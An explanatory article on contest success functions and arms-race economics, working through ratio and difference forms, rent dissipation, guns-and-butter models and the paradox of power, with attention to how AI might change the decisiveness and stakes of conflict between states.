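# Contest Success Functions and Arms Race Spending in the Age of AI

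## What a contest success function is

A contest success function is a rule that turns rivals' efforts into each rival's probability of winning a prize, or share of the prize if it can be split. Economists use such rules to study wars, lobbying, lawsuits, patent races, elections and sport, where contestants cannot recover their effort whether or not they win. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2012), in *Contest Functions*, liken the rule to a production function, which describes how labour and machines turn into goods. In a contest, however, the inputs work against each other, so a side's chance of winning rises with its own effort and falls with its opponent's.

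The shape of a contest success function determines how much a small lead is worth, and AI may be changing that shape. *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (Trager et al., 2024) calls a race more decisive when small leads in performance produce larger probabilities of victory, and finds that such races are usually more dangerous. The danger in its model comes from rivals who cut safety to get ahead. Whether rivals also spend more when AI makes a small lead worth more is a separate question, and calculating exactly how much more requires a formula.

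### Ratios and differences

Let two sides put in efforts x1 and x2, which could be dollars, soldiers or computer chips. The most common formula gives side 1 the probability

p1 = x1^m / (x1^m + x2^m)

and leaves the rest to side 2. This is the ratio form: only the ratio of the two efforts matters. The economist Gordon Tullock used it to study rent-seeking, the pursuit of government favours by lobbying. The exponent m is decisiveness, and it sets how strongly an advantage in effort raises the chance of winning. Side 1's odds against side 2 are simply (x1/x2)^m.

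Suppose side 1 commits 60 units of effort and side 2 commits 40. At m = 1 each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort, so side 1 wins with probability 0.60. With the same efforts, that probability is 0.55 at m = 0.5 and 0.77 at m = 3. At m = 20 side 1 wins more than 3,000 times for every loss. As m falls towards zero, the contest becomes a lottery in which effort makes no difference. As m grows without limit, it becomes an all-pay auction, in which the higher effort always wins and no contestant recovers its effort. *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (Hirshleifer, 1989) places the combat equations of the engineer Frederick Lanchester at that extreme, because in them the larger force, adjusted for fighting quality, always wins.

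Extra effort pays best between equals. When two sides are level, one per cent more effort adds about m/4 of a percentage point to a side's chance: a quarter of a point at m = 1, three quarters at m = 3. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, make the same point about cost. A higher m makes a better chance of winning cheaper to buy, which is the basic reason to expect close rivals to spend more as m rises. (They call m "effectiveness"; Hirshleifer's first name for it was the "mass effect parameter".)

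Hirshleifer's alternative is the difference form, in which only the gap between the two efforts matters:

p1 = 1 / (1 + exp(k(x2 − x1)))

This is the S-shaped logistic curve, and k has the same role as m in the ratio form. The two forms can give similar answers for one pair of efforts but different answers when the scale of the efforts changes.

| Efforts | Ratio form, m = 1 | Ratio form, m = 3 | Difference form, k = 0.04 |
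|---|---|---|---|
| 60 against 40 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| 600 against 400 | 0.60 | 0.77 | almost 1 |
| 1,060 against 1,040 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.69 |

The choice matters when budgets grow fast. If two rivals both multiply their spending by ten, their odds stay the same under the ratio form, but under the difference form a modest advantage becomes a near-certain win. Under the difference form, then, a build-up on both sides makes the contest more lopsided even if technology doesn't change. The ratio form is probably the safer default for comparisons across decades, because m has no units, while the value of k depends on whether one counts in dollars or in millions of dollars. *New contest success functions* (2014) characterizes a family of intermediate rules that mix the two assumptions about scale.

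### Effort and luck

In *A stochastic derivation of the ratio form of contest success functions*, Jia (2008) uses luck to explain why the side with more effort sometimes loses. Each side's performance is its effort multiplied by a random shock, which stands for things like weather, morale, a broken code or a bad order, and the better performance wins. If the efforts are x1 and x2 and the shocks are θ1 and θ2, side 1 wins whenever x1θ1 is greater than x2θ2.

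Jia shows that shocks with an inverse exponential distribution yield the ratio form exactly. Such a shock falls below a value z with probability exp(−a·z^−m), where a is a positive constant. Side 1's performance therefore falls below a level y with probability exp(−a·x1^m·y^−m), and the same formula holds for side 2 with x2 in place of x1. Side 1's chance of winning is the probability that side 2 falls below y, averaged over the distribution of side 1's performance y. This average equals x1^m / (x1^m + x2^m).

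The exponent m describes how widely luck varies. Under Jia's distribution, the luckier side's shock is more than 3^(1/m) times the other's in half of all contests. That factor is 9 at m = 0.5, 3 at m = 1, about 1.4 at m = 3 and 1.06 at m = 20. A side with 40 units against 60 needs a shock more than 1.5 times its opponent's to win, which is common at m = 1 and extremely rare at m = 20. In this sense decisiveness is the inverse of noise, where noise means everything other than effort that affects the outcome. The terms can be confusing, because *Technologies of Conflict* (Jia and Skaperdas, 2011) reports that Jia interprets the exponent itself as the "noise" of the conflict, although a *low* exponent makes a conflict noisy.

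In research races, the ratio form can arise without anyone choosing a distribution to produce it. Jia and colleagues describe a model by the economists Michael Baye and Heidrun Hoppe in which firms run independent trials and the firm with the best single result takes the patent. If one firm runs 60 trials and another runs 40, each of the 100 trials is equally likely to be the best, so the first firm wins with probability 0.60, as in the ratio form at m = 1. The result depends on the trials being independent and equally promising, so it would not apply to a firm whose every experiment builds on the last.

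If the shock adds to effort instead of multiplying it, and follows the extreme value distribution, the result is the difference form. This explains the middle row of the table, because an added shock stays the same size as the forces grow and so has little effect when they are large, while a multiplied shock grows with them.

### Skaperdas's axioms

Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest success functions*, started from a short list of reasonable properties and asked which rules satisfy them. Rai and Sarin (2007), in *Parametric Contest Success Functions*, list these properties: each side's chance of winning lies between zero and one, and the chances add up to one; more effort never lowers a side's own chance; and a side's identity does not affect its chance, so equal efforts earn equal chances.

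Two further axioms concern contests among several rivals. At m = 1, efforts of 60, 40 and 100 give chances of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.50. Consistency requires that if the third rival drops out, the other two keep their relative odds of three to two. Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that the outcome between those two not depend on how much the absent rival had spent. Together these axioms imply that each side's chance is some increasing function of its own effort, divided by the sum of that function over all the rivals.

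One last axiom determines the form of the function. It is the ratio form if multiplying every effort by the same factor leaves the chances of winning unchanged, and the difference form if adding the same amount to every effort leaves them unchanged.

That last step is weakly justified. Rai and Sarin admit that they have no genuine justification for their version of the scaling axiom, and they say Skaperdas has none for his. Jia and colleagues call the property analytically convenient and suspect that this explains the formula's popularity. Yu (2025), in *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts*, also points out that the proofs work only with three or more contestants and that counterexamples exist for two, the number in most arms race models. The axioms show what one accepts in adopting a formula, but finding out whether wars obey it, and at what value of m, takes data on actual battles.

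### Which form fits which war

Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to apply under nearly ideal conditions, with a uniform battlefield, full information and weapons that never lose their effect. He expected the difference form to suit wars with sanctuaries and refuges, poor information, and a victor who suffers from fatigue and distraction, where the beaten side can still keep something.

Hirshleifer also cited the old saying that God is on the side of the larger battalions, which suggests that a force gains the most when it grows from slightly smaller than the enemy's to slightly larger. The difference form is steepest exactly where the two forces are equal, but the ratio form is steepest too early. Against an opponent with 100 units at m = 3, returns to extra effort start to diminish at about 79 units, where the chance of winning is only one third. Hirshleifer found some support in the military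 historian Trevor Dupuy's curves for Allied and German forces in the Second World War, which generally bend near the point where the forces are equal. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) reports earlier work that keeps the ratio form but varies the exponent, with a high one for conventional war and a low one for guerrilla war.

Hirshleifer's main objection to the ratio form is that a side that spends nothing loses everything to an opponent who spends even a single dollar. Yet nations do surrender and keep part of what they had, since it is hard for a conqueror to find and carry off all the spoils. Mutual disarmament is also unstable under the ratio form, because if neither side had any arms, the smallest force would raise its owner's chance of winning from one half to certainty. The difference form avoids both results. At k = 0.04, an unarmed side facing 40 units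 keeps a 0.17 chance of winning, or a 0.17 share of the prize. In Hirshleifer's example, the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other; the first spends about 66, and the second submits and still keeps about 7 per cent. *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* later analysed the model in full and found that it always settles into peace, submission, insurgency or war, and that advances in weaponry are an important driver of conflict.

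Yu fixes this by giving each side a headstart, a constant added to the term for its effort. With m = 1 and headstarts of 10 units each, an unarmed side facing 40 units again has a 0.17 chance of winning. But the odds now shift when both sides double their efforts. The objection about zero effort matters little for great powers that already spend heavily, because none of them is near zero. It matters more for proposals under which rivals would give up a weapon altogether.

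### Decisiveness, stake, balance and parity

Claims that AI will "shift the balance of power" run together four different things. A single expression keeps them apart. Let side 1 be the defender, and let its expected gain be

V · φx1^m / (φx1^m + (1 − φ)x2^m) − x1

V is the stake, or what can change hands through conflict. For a whole economy, it is the fraction of output that an enemy can seize. The exponent m is decisiveness, as before. The weight φ, which Garfinkel and Skaperdas use for a defender's advantage, captures the offence-defence balance, which is whether a unit of spending buys more in attack or in defence. Parity holds when the rivals are close in strength, in costs and in how much they value the prize.

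Decisiveness and the offence-defence balance are the pair people most easily confuse. Suppose an attacker has 60 units, a defender has 40, and the defender's advantage, φ, is 0.6. The odds are even when decisiveness, m, is 1, but with φ unchanged the attacker's probability of winning rises to 0.69 when m is 3. A highly decisive contest can also favour the defender. *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers* (2021) models an invasion in which the higher score wins for certain, the most decisive contest possible, and the defender still holds the stronger position.

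AI could raise or lower decisiveness, m. Better sensors and more reliable weapons would raise it by reducing noise, while systems that fail unpredictably would lower it. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) cites a RAND assessment from the same year that cheaper uncrewed systems may make quantity more cost-effective and favour "affordable mass". If that is right, the number of systems will matter more, though RAND also expects sophisticated platforms to still have a role.

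The stake can grow without any change in m. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *How AI-enabled Targeting Could Intensify Global Arms Competition* links pressure on military spending to the fear that AI targeting leaves a state's critical assets more exposed. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models an AI race between states with separate parameters for the value of winning and the chance that the first side to break an agreement wins.

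*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) measures the offence-defence balance in cyber conflict as the ratio of the attacker's marginal effectiveness to the defender's. When this ratio is below one, a unit of defensive AI reduces insecurity by more than a unit of offensive AI increases it.

Parity depends on who has the technology. The Dupuy Institute, summarizing the political scientist Stephen Biddle, distinguishes inventions that favour attack or defence for everyone, such as the tank and the machine gun, from an advantage one state holds over another whichever of them attacks. AI could break parity if, as the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues, it favours first movers and states able to integrate it at scale. It could also narrow the gap between weak and strong actors. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers whether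 artificial general intelligence would upset the nuclear balance or mainly spread destructive power.

Whether rivals stay at parity over time also depends on decisiveness, m. In *The Macrotechnology of Conflict* (2000), Hirshleifer reasons that each success makes the next one easier, so one side will probably end up dominant unless m is fairly low. He likewise concludes in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995) that rivals can keep coexisting without a ruler only if m is low enough and their incomes stay above what they need to survive.

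## How much rivals spend to win a fixed prize

Take two rivals who each want a prize worth V and who each decide how much to spend on winning it. The prize keeps the same value whatever they do. (A whole economy is a harder case, because arms spending there eats into the output at stake.) Under the ratio form, side 1's expected gain is

V · x1^m / (x1^m + x2^m) − x1

and side 2's is the mirror image. The usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of spending levels at which neither side can gain by changing its own level alone. Side 1 keeps adding to its spending until the last dollar buys exactly one dollar's worth of extra winning chance:

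V · m · x1^(m−1) · x2^m / (x1^m + x2^m)² = 1

Identical rivals spend the same amount x, so the left-hand side reduces to mV/(4x), and each side spends x = mV/4. The same answer follows from the rule that, between equals, one per cent more effort adds m/4 of a percentage point to the chance of winning. The extra effort costs x/100 and is worth mV/400, and these are equal when x = mV/4.

Together the rivals spend mV/2. For a prize worth 100, the total is 25 at m = 0.5, 50 at m = 1 and 100 at m = 2. The rivals therefore use up a fraction m/2 of the prize's value, which economists call dissipation. Each side wins half the time at every m, so the higher spending only reduces what each can expect to have left after spending, from 37.5 at m = 0.5 to 25 at m = 1 and nothing at m = 2.

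Total spending rises with the number of rivals. The formula for each contestant's expected gain in *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) implies that n identical rivals for a prize worth V spend mV(n−1)/n in total, until that total reaches V. At m = 1 and V = 100, three rivals spend about 67 in total and ten spend 90. Three rivals spend the full value of the prize once m reaches 1.5, and a larger number of rivals would do so at a lower m.

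### Above m = 2

At m = 3, the same formula has each side spending 75, or 150 in all, for a prize worth 100. Each side would lose 25 on average, so it would do better to stay out. But if one side stays out, the other can win with a token sum, which gives the first a reason to come back. No pair of fixed spending levels is stable, so in game theory terms the contest has no equilibrium in pure strategies.

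Tullock wrote at length about whether rivals might spend more than the prize is worth. In *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*, Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994) showed that they cannot do so on average in equilibrium. A side that spends nothing cannot lose money, so in equilibrium neither side expects to lose money. Somebody always wins the prize, so the two sides' expected gains add up to its value, V, minus expected total spending. That sum cannot be negative, so expected total spending cannot exceed V. The argument requires only that the two sides' chances of winning add up to one, so it isn't limited to the ratio form.

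Above m = 2 the equilibrium is in mixed strategies, meaning each side draws its spending at random, with probabilities its opponent cannot exploit. Ewerhart (2014) calculated these probabilities in *Mixed equilibria in Tullock contests*. For m = 3 and a prize of 100, a side spends about 60 with probability 0.79, about 14 with probability 0.14, about 5 with probability 0.04, and ever smaller amounts with ever lower probabilities. Each side spends 50 on average, so together they spend an average of 100, the whole value of the prize.

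A side that spends an amount in the gaps loses money on average. If it spends 35, it wins about a third of the time, so it gets back about 33. Ewerhart calls this the cost of being "halfhearted", since 35 is too little against an opponent who spends heavily and more than necessary against one who doesn't.

In about 63 per cent of these contests, both sides spend 60, for a total of 120 on a prize worth 100. So rivals can overspend in a particular contest, even though they don't on average. Governments don't set defence budgets at random, so the mixed strategy makes more sense as a statement that neither rival can forecast how hard the other will try. If either could, it would change its own plans.

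As m grows, the amounts a side might spend get closer together, until in the all-pay auction it is equally likely to spend any sum between zero and V. The average is still V/2. In *Rent seeking and rent dissipation*, Alcalde and Dahm (2010) proved that an equilibrium with complete dissipation exists for a broad class of contest success functions, including the ratio form when m is at least 2. Their proof left open whether other equilibria with less spending might also exist. In *Contests with small noise and the robustness of the all-pay auction*, Ewerhart (2017) gave conditions under which every equilibrium has the same total spending as the all-pay auction. Between equals, then, total spending rises linearly with m up to m = 2 and stays at V after that.

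People in a laboratory experiment spent roughly what theory predicts. The economists Millner and Pratt had pairs of subjects compete for eight dollars, and Baye and colleagues later reanalysed the results. At m = 1, the average subject spent $2.24, close to the predicted $2. At m = 3, the average was $3.34, compared with a correct prediction of about $3.90. This result had looked like a failure of the theory when the prediction was thought to be $6. Tripling m raised spending by half, though in theory it should have nearly doubled, and Baye and colleagues suspect that risk aversion explains the shortfall. The test was imperfect because subjects could briefly keep adding to their spending instead of choosing once.

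The plateau in spending above m = 2 is also less general than the rise before it. *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (2026) analyses a different rule, with its own parameter for competitive pressure, and finds that spending between equal rivals peaks at moderate pressure, then declines as they start to randomize. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) proves that rivals always spend less than V in total when a multi-battle contest can end after a finite number of battles, and attributes this partly to discouragement. An arms race that lasts for years is more like a series of battles than a single draw, so V is better treated as an upper limit on spending than as a forecast.

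### Unequal rivals

If the prize is worth 100 to side 1 but only 20 to side 2, then at m = 1 side 1 spends 13.9 and side 2 spends 2.8, a total of 16.7. Two rivals who each valued the prize at 100 would spend 50 between them.

In the all-pay auction the total drops to 12. Side 2 will never spend more than 20, so side 1 can be sure of winning by spending just over 20, which guarantees it a gain of about 80. The formulas in *Lotteries vs. All-Pay Auctions in Fair and Biased Contests* (Epstein, Mealem and Nitzan) give average spending of 10 for side 1 and 2 for side 2. Because side 2 spends nothing four times out of five, side 1 can spend less than 20 on average and still win 90 per cent of the time.

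How much the weaker rival is discouraged from spending depends on how decisive the contest is, meaning how far effort rather than luck determines the winner. When luck matters a great deal, a small outlay gives the weaker side a real chance of winning, and the stronger side has to spend something to limit that chance. The same outlay gives the weaker side almost no chance if effort decides everything.

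The totals below follow from the formulas of Epstein and colleagues and of Sahm (2022), in *Optimal Accuracy of Unbiased Tullock Contests with Two Heterogeneous Players*.

| Value of the prize to each side | Total at m = 0.5 | Total at m = 1 | Total at m = 2 or more | Highest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 100.0 | 100.0, from m = 2 |
| 100 and 80 | 22.4 | 44.4 | 72.0 | 73.3, at m = 1.69 |
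| 100 and 50 | 18.2 | 33.3 | 37.5 | 41.6, at m = 1.38 |
| 100 and 20 | 12.8 | 16.7 | 12.0 | 16.7, at m = 0.96 |

Sahm proves that for any two unequal valuations, total spending first rises with m and then falls, and that it peaks at a lower m when the gap is wider. Wang's *The Optimal Accuracy Level in Asymmetric Contests* (2010) reaches the same conclusion for rivals who differ in ability. Epstein and colleagues report that the all-pay auction produces less spending than m = 1 once one side values the prize more than 1 + √2 (about 2.4) times as highly as the other. When the gap is smaller, such as 100 against 80, going from m = 1 to the all-pay auction raises spending, in this case by more than half.

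Hostile states probably differ less in how much they want to win than in what they can get for their money. Total spending is still lower in the all-pay auction than at m = 1 when the sides differ in this way. If both sides value the prize at 100 dollars, but side 2 pays five dollars for effort that costs side 1 one dollar, dividing side 2's payoff by five gives the earlier problem, with the same efforts and chances of winning. Each side now spends 13.9 dollars at m = 1 and an average of 10 dollars in the all-pay auction, so the total falls from 27.8 to 20 dollars.

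All of this assumes that each side knows how strong the other is. *Incomplete Information and Rent Dissipation in Deterministic Contests* (Kirkegaard, 2010) shows that the finding that inequality lowers spending in the all-pay auction depends crucially on this assumption. A weaker state gives up only if it knows it is weaker, and military programmes are often secret, which seriously limits how well the model applies to actual rivals.

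### Peace, submission, insurgency and war

Under the difference form, where an unarmed side keeps some chance of winning, one or both sides may choose to spend nothing. Hirshleifer gave an example of each case, using k = 0.04 in both.

In the first case, the prize is worth 100 to each side and neither has any arms. The first dollar either side spends raises its chance of winning by k/4, or one percentage point, which is worth one dollar. Each further dollar adds less because the curve is steepest where the two sides are level. Neither side gains by arming, so both spend nothing and expect 50 each. Under the ratio form at m = 1, they would spend a combined 50 on the same prize.

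This kind of peace lasts as long as kV is at most 4, so either a larger stake (V) or a more decisive technology (k) can end it. With V = 100, raising k from 0.04 to 0.05 is enough to do so.

The second example is the earlier case of submission, where the prize is worth 400 to side 1 and 100 to side 2. If side 2 spends nothing, side 1 spends until k · V1 · p1 · (1 − p1) equals 1, at p1 = 0.933 and a spending level of 65.8. Side 2's first dollar would then raise its chance of winning by only a quarter of a percentage point, worth 25 cents. Matching side 1's spending would cost 65.8 and give side 2 an even chance, worth 50. Side 2 does better to submit and keep its 0.067 chance, worth 6.7. Side 1's expected gain, after its spending, is 307.4.

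More decisiveness again reduces spending between these unequal rivals. If k rises from 0.04 to 0.05, side 2 still submits, and side 1 can cut its spending from 65.8 to 57.7. The same change in k would have ended the peace between the two equal rivals.

Hirshleifer left open what happens when neither peace nor submission is stable. *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* adds two outcomes, insurgency and war, and proves that each pair of valuations of the prize leads to exactly one of these four outcomes. In an insurgency, the stronger side spends a steady amount, while the weaker side usually spends nothing but occasionally spends more than the stronger side. In a war, both sides vary their spending unpredictably.

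If side 2 values the prize at 150 instead of 100, Hirshleifer's second example resembles an insurgency. By the paper's formulas, side 1 now always spends about 79. Side 2 spends nothing in about 81 per cent of cases and about 112 in the rest, and it wins nearly 80 per cent of the time when it attacks. Average total spending rises from 66 to about 100 because side 2, though still weaker, is now strong enough to be worth guarding against.

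The paper's historical examples are less rigorous than its mathematics, but they help show how one outcome turns into another. The fur trade made firearms affordable for Native Americans from the early seventeenth century, which could have moved a conflict from submission to insurgency and then to war. The atomic bomb, a large advance that only one side had, moved a conflict from war to submission. More noise can turn war into peace, while more accurate targeting or cheaper weapons, such as armed drones, can do the opposite.

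"War" in the model doesn't necessarily mean fighting. Effort can be either money for weapons that nobody fires or the cost of actual fighting, and the two are mathematically the same. Ewerhart, who wrote the typology, admits to having no answer to whether the Cold War would count as war or peace.

When more than two rivals compete, most may drop out. *The n-player Hirshleifer contest* finds that when noise is high or intermediate, at most one side spends anything. As noise disappears, at least two sides spend up to the second-highest value that any of them places on the prize, and the others eventually drop out.

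### A claim to test

In both the ratio form and the difference form, greater decisiveness raises spending when rivals are near parity and lowers it when one side is far ahead. This claim can be tested against actual rivalries. In the ratio form, moving from m = 1 to the all-pay auction lowers spending when one side's advantage exceeds roughly 2.4 to one.

The claim assumes a constant stake, but a new weapon may well change the stake and the gap between rivals as well as m. Steady spending between close rivals would not refute the claim if m was already above 2, because their combined spending would already match the value of the prize. With the stake unchanged, it would count against the claim if close rivals cut their spending as their weapons became more decisive, or if a dominant power and a weak one both spent more.

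## How much of an economy goes into arms

The people, machines and materials that go into weapons cannot produce anything else, so rivals who arm against each other also shrink the output they are competing for. Models with a fixed prize leave this out. The guns-and-butter model includes it, with guns standing for arms and butter for everything that people consume. Garfinkel and Skaperdas credit the economist Trygve Haavelmo with the first version, from 1954. Haavelmo's version had little influence, and Hirshleifer revived the idea in the late 1980s.

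Take two equal economies, each with resources R. Side 1 puts G1 into arms and turns the remaining R − G1 into output, and side 2 does the same with G2. All the output goes into a common pool, and side 1 either wins the whole pool with probability p1 or receives p1 as its share. Its expected income is

p1 · (2R − G1 − G2)

One more unit of arms raises p1 but takes a unit out of the pool, which costs side 1 only the fraction p1 of that unit. Under the ratio form, an extra unit of arms between equals raises p1 by m/(4G). The pool is 2(R − G) and p1 is one half, so side 1 stops arming when

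m/(4G) · 2(R − G) = 1/2

Solving for G gives the share of resources that goes into arms:

G/R = m/(1 + m)

Each side spends 33 per cent of its resources on arms at m = 0.5, 50 per cent at m = 1 and 67 per cent at m = 2, where a higher m means a more decisive contest. Each still gets half the pool, so greater decisiveness only makes both poorer. Out of resources of 100, each side consumes 67, 50 and 33 respectively.

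With a fixed prize of 2R, each side would spend 25, 50 or 100 per cent of its resources at the same three values of m. Two effects explain the difference. When a side gives up output to arm, its rival bears half the loss, which encourages arming, but the prize also shrinks as both sides arm. The first effect is stronger below m = 1 and the second above it.

Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, say that economists typically assume m is at most 1 to make sure that an equilibrium with fixed spending levels exists. That assumption would cap the arms share at 50 per cent. But it is a mathematical convenience that the model doesn't need when all output is at stake. A side that didn't arm would then lose everything, so it would never do better by not arming, however high m is.

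### When only part of output is at stake

Countries at peace usually spend a few per cent of their output on the military, far less than any of these figures. The simplest explanation within the model is that most output is hard to seize. Let s be the fraction of each side's output that can change hands, and let each side keep the rest for certain. Side 1's expected income becomes

(1 − s)(R − G1) + s · p1 · (2R − G1 − G2)

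A unit of arms now costs side 1 the full value of the secure output it gives up, and its own share of the contested output. The same steps as before lead to

G/R = ms/(2 − s + ms)

| Stake, s | Arms share at m = 0.5 | Arms share at m = 1 | Arms share at m = 2 | Highest m with fixed spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.3% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 2.05 |
| 20% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 18.2% | 2.25 |
| 50% | 14.3% | 25.0% | 40.0% | 3 |
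| 100% | 33.3% | 50.0% | 66.7% | no limit |

The stakes in the table are hypothetical, and the shares are not calibrated to any actual country. For small stakes, the formula is close to ms/2. This matches the fixed-prize result, because the contested output is worth about 2sR and each side spends a fraction m/4 of it.

*Geopolitical Frictions and Technology Transfers* (Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2025) uses the same set-up with m = 1, where the arms share of equal countries is exactly half the stake. It also interprets the stake, s, as the probability of a contest over all output. For a country that cares only about its average income, a guaranteed contest over 5 per cent of output is equivalent to a 5 per cent chance of a contest over all of it. A small stake can therefore describe either a dispute over a border province or a remote danger of total defeat.

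The last column of the table comes from asking whether a side would do better without arms. In equilibrium each side has an income of R − G, and a side that disarms keeps at least (1 − s)R. Arming is therefore worthwhile only if G is no more than sR. Putting the formula for the arms share into that condition gives

m ≤ (2 − s)/(1 − s)

At the highest m that satisfies this, the arms share equals s. Above that m, the sides vary their spending unpredictably, as they do above m = 2 when the prize is fixed, but the average arms share still cannot exceed s. Each side can secure (1 − s)R by not arming, and the two incomes add up to the output left after arming, so together the sides cannot spend more than 2sR on average. This argument applies to any contest success function, including the difference form.

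The stake therefore limits how much decisiveness can raise arms spending. At m = 1 the arms share is s/2, and greater decisiveness can at most double it. If AI made conflict far more decisive but left the stake at 5 per cent, arms spending would rise from 2.5 per cent to no more than 5 per cent on average. In this model, a country that puts 40 per cent of its resources into arms must have at least 40 per cent at stake. The limit assumes that leaders care only about average income. Leaders who fear for their lives, or for the survival of the state, may spend more than the output they could lose.

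### Whether growth raises the share

R does not appear in the ratio-form formulas, so if both economies double in size, they also double their arms, and the share of the economy that goes into arms stays the same. This holds whether growth comes from more resources or better technology. Camacho and colleagues treat an advance in general-purpose technology, which helps produce both guns and butter, as equivalent to a larger endowment of resources. In Garfinkel and Skaperdas's version, a technology that raises only civilian productivity, equally on both sides, also leaves the share unchanged.

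The difference form gives another answer. Between equals, an extra unit of arms raises p1 by k/4, however large the two forces already are. With all output at stake, side 1 stops arming when

k/4 · 2(R − G) = 1/2

which means that R − G = 1/k. The arms share is then

G/R = 1 − 1/(kR)

as long as kR is greater than 1, and zero otherwise. At k = 0.02 it is zero for R = 50, 50 per cent for R = 100 and 75 per cent for R = 200. Each side consumes 50 units in all three cases, so every unit of growth beyond the first 50 goes into arms. Since only the product kR matters, a technology that makes each unit of spending on weapons more effective has the same effect on the share as a larger economy.

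The two forms give different results because under the ratio form an absolute lead in arms matters less as forces grow, while under the difference form it matters just as much. When both sides double in size, an extra unit of arms under the ratio form shifts the odds half as much as before, which exactly offsets the doubling of the pool. Under the difference form, it shifts the odds as much as before, so the expected gain from that unit doubles with the pool.

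*Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation* (Hwang, 2009) questions the assumptions behind both the difference form and the ratio form. The difference form gives 1,001 fighters against 1,000 the same chance of winning as two against one. The ratio form gives 2,000 against 1,000 that same chance. But one extra fighter should matter less in a large battle than in a small one, while a two-to-one advantage may matter more.

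Hwang's solution is an intermediate form with a parameter called the elasticity of augmentation, ρ. It describes how many fighters a side must add to keep its chance of winning constant when its opponent adds one. In Hwang's form that number is (x1/x2)^ρ. A side that is twice as large as its opponent must add one fighter if ρ = 0, two if ρ = 1 and about 1.4 if ρ = 0.5. The formula is

p1 = exp(κ·x1^(1−ρ)/(1−ρ)) / [exp(κ·x1^(1−ρ)/(1−ρ)) + exp(κ·x2^(1−ρ)/(1−ρ))]

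where κ is decisiveness. At ρ = 0 this is the difference form and κ is k. As ρ approaches 1 it becomes the ratio form and κ becomes m.

With ρ = 0.5 and κ = 0.141, two fighters beat one with probability 0.53, and 2,000 beat 1,000 with probability 0.98, but 1,001 have almost no advantage over 1,000. The intermediate form avoids the odd implication that one extra fighter is worth as much in a large battle as in a small one.

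Hwang (2011), in *Technology of military conflict, military spending, and war*, applies this form to the choice between guns and butter. When equal rivals contest all output, the condition for an equilibrium is

R − G = G^ρ/κ

If ρ is below 1, the right-hand side grows more slowly than G, so consumption takes a shrinking share of a growing economy and the arms share approaches 1. The values of m, κ and k in this table make all three forms agree at R = 100.

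| Resources of each side, R | Ratio form, m = 1 | Intermediate form, ρ = 0.5 | Difference form, k = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 38% | 0% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 50% | 61% | 75% |
| 400 | 50% | 70% | 88% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 80% | 95% |

The share approaches 100 per cent only if all output is at stake. If only 5 per cent is at stake, the average share cannot exceed 5 per cent, however large the economies become. Under the difference form with k = 0.02, neither side arms until R reaches 1,950. Under the intermediate form in the table, the share is 0.13 per cent at R = 100 and 1.3 per cent at R = 1,000, so growth can multiply a small military burden many times before the stake limits it.

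Whether growth matters therefore depends on the value of ρ in actual conflicts. Hwang's estimate from seventeenth-century European battles is close to 1, which favours the ratio form and a constant share. Growth may also change what countries fight with and what they fight over. *The Rise and Fall of Armies* presents a model in which faster growth can reduce military spending in the long run.

### The paradox of power

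Real rivals are rarely equal in size. Suppose side 1 has resources of 140 and side 2 has 60, with all output at stake and m = 1. Each side puts 50 units into arms, the same as if each had resources of 100. That is 36 per cent of side 1's resources and 83 per cent of side 2's. Each side has an equal chance of winning the remaining 100 units of output, so both have an expected income of 50, even though side 2 has less than half of side 1's resources.

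*The Paradox of Power* (Hirshleifer, 1991) gave this tendency its name. Poorer contestants often improve their position relative to richer ones because they have reason to put a larger share of their resources into fighting. In the example, both sides give up the same amount of output for a unit of arms and gain the same increase in their chance of winning, so they arm equally until the poorer one runs out of resources. Hirshleifer distinguished a strong form of the paradox, in which incomes become equal, from a weak form, in which the gap only narrows.

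The paradox disappears if conflict is decisive enough, which in this example means m above about 3.8. At m = 3, side 2 puts all 60 of its units into arms, and side 1 responds with about 73. Side 1 then gets 64 per cent of the output, less than its 70 per cent share of the resources, so the paradox still holds in its weak form. At m = 5, side 1 gets 76 per cent of the output, more than its share of the resources.

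Rivals still tend to arm equally when the stake is smaller. If two countries have resources of 100 and 50, a stake of 5 per cent and m = 1, each spends about 1.9 units under the formula of Camacho and colleagues, or 1.9 per cent of the larger economy and 3.8 per cent of the smaller one. The model thus predicts that the smaller rival will carry the heavier military burden, but with so little at stake, the smaller country catches up only slightly.

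A country with higher civilian productivity can end up worse off than its rival. Suppose both sides have resources of 100, m = 1 and all output is at stake, but side 1 produces twice as much output from each unit of resources. Side 1 then gives up twice as much output for each unit it puts into arms, so it arms less, with 44 units against 62. It wins 41 per cent of the time and has an expected income of 62, compared with 88 for its rival. If side 1 were only as productive as side 2, each would have an expected income of 50, so side 1's higher productivity raises its own expected income by 12 and its rival's by 38.

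Skaperdas (2005), in *Anarchy*, likens this result to the invasions of settled states by poorer peoples from Central Asia, which the historian Ibn Khaldun explained as a recurring cycle. Skaperdas also warns against taking the result literally, because more productive countries are sometimes more powerful. The example assumes that both sides care only about average income and that their products are interchangeable. If either assumption fails, the side with more resources tends to have more power. The example also assumes that the technology does not help in making weapons, which is hard to defend for computing or AI.

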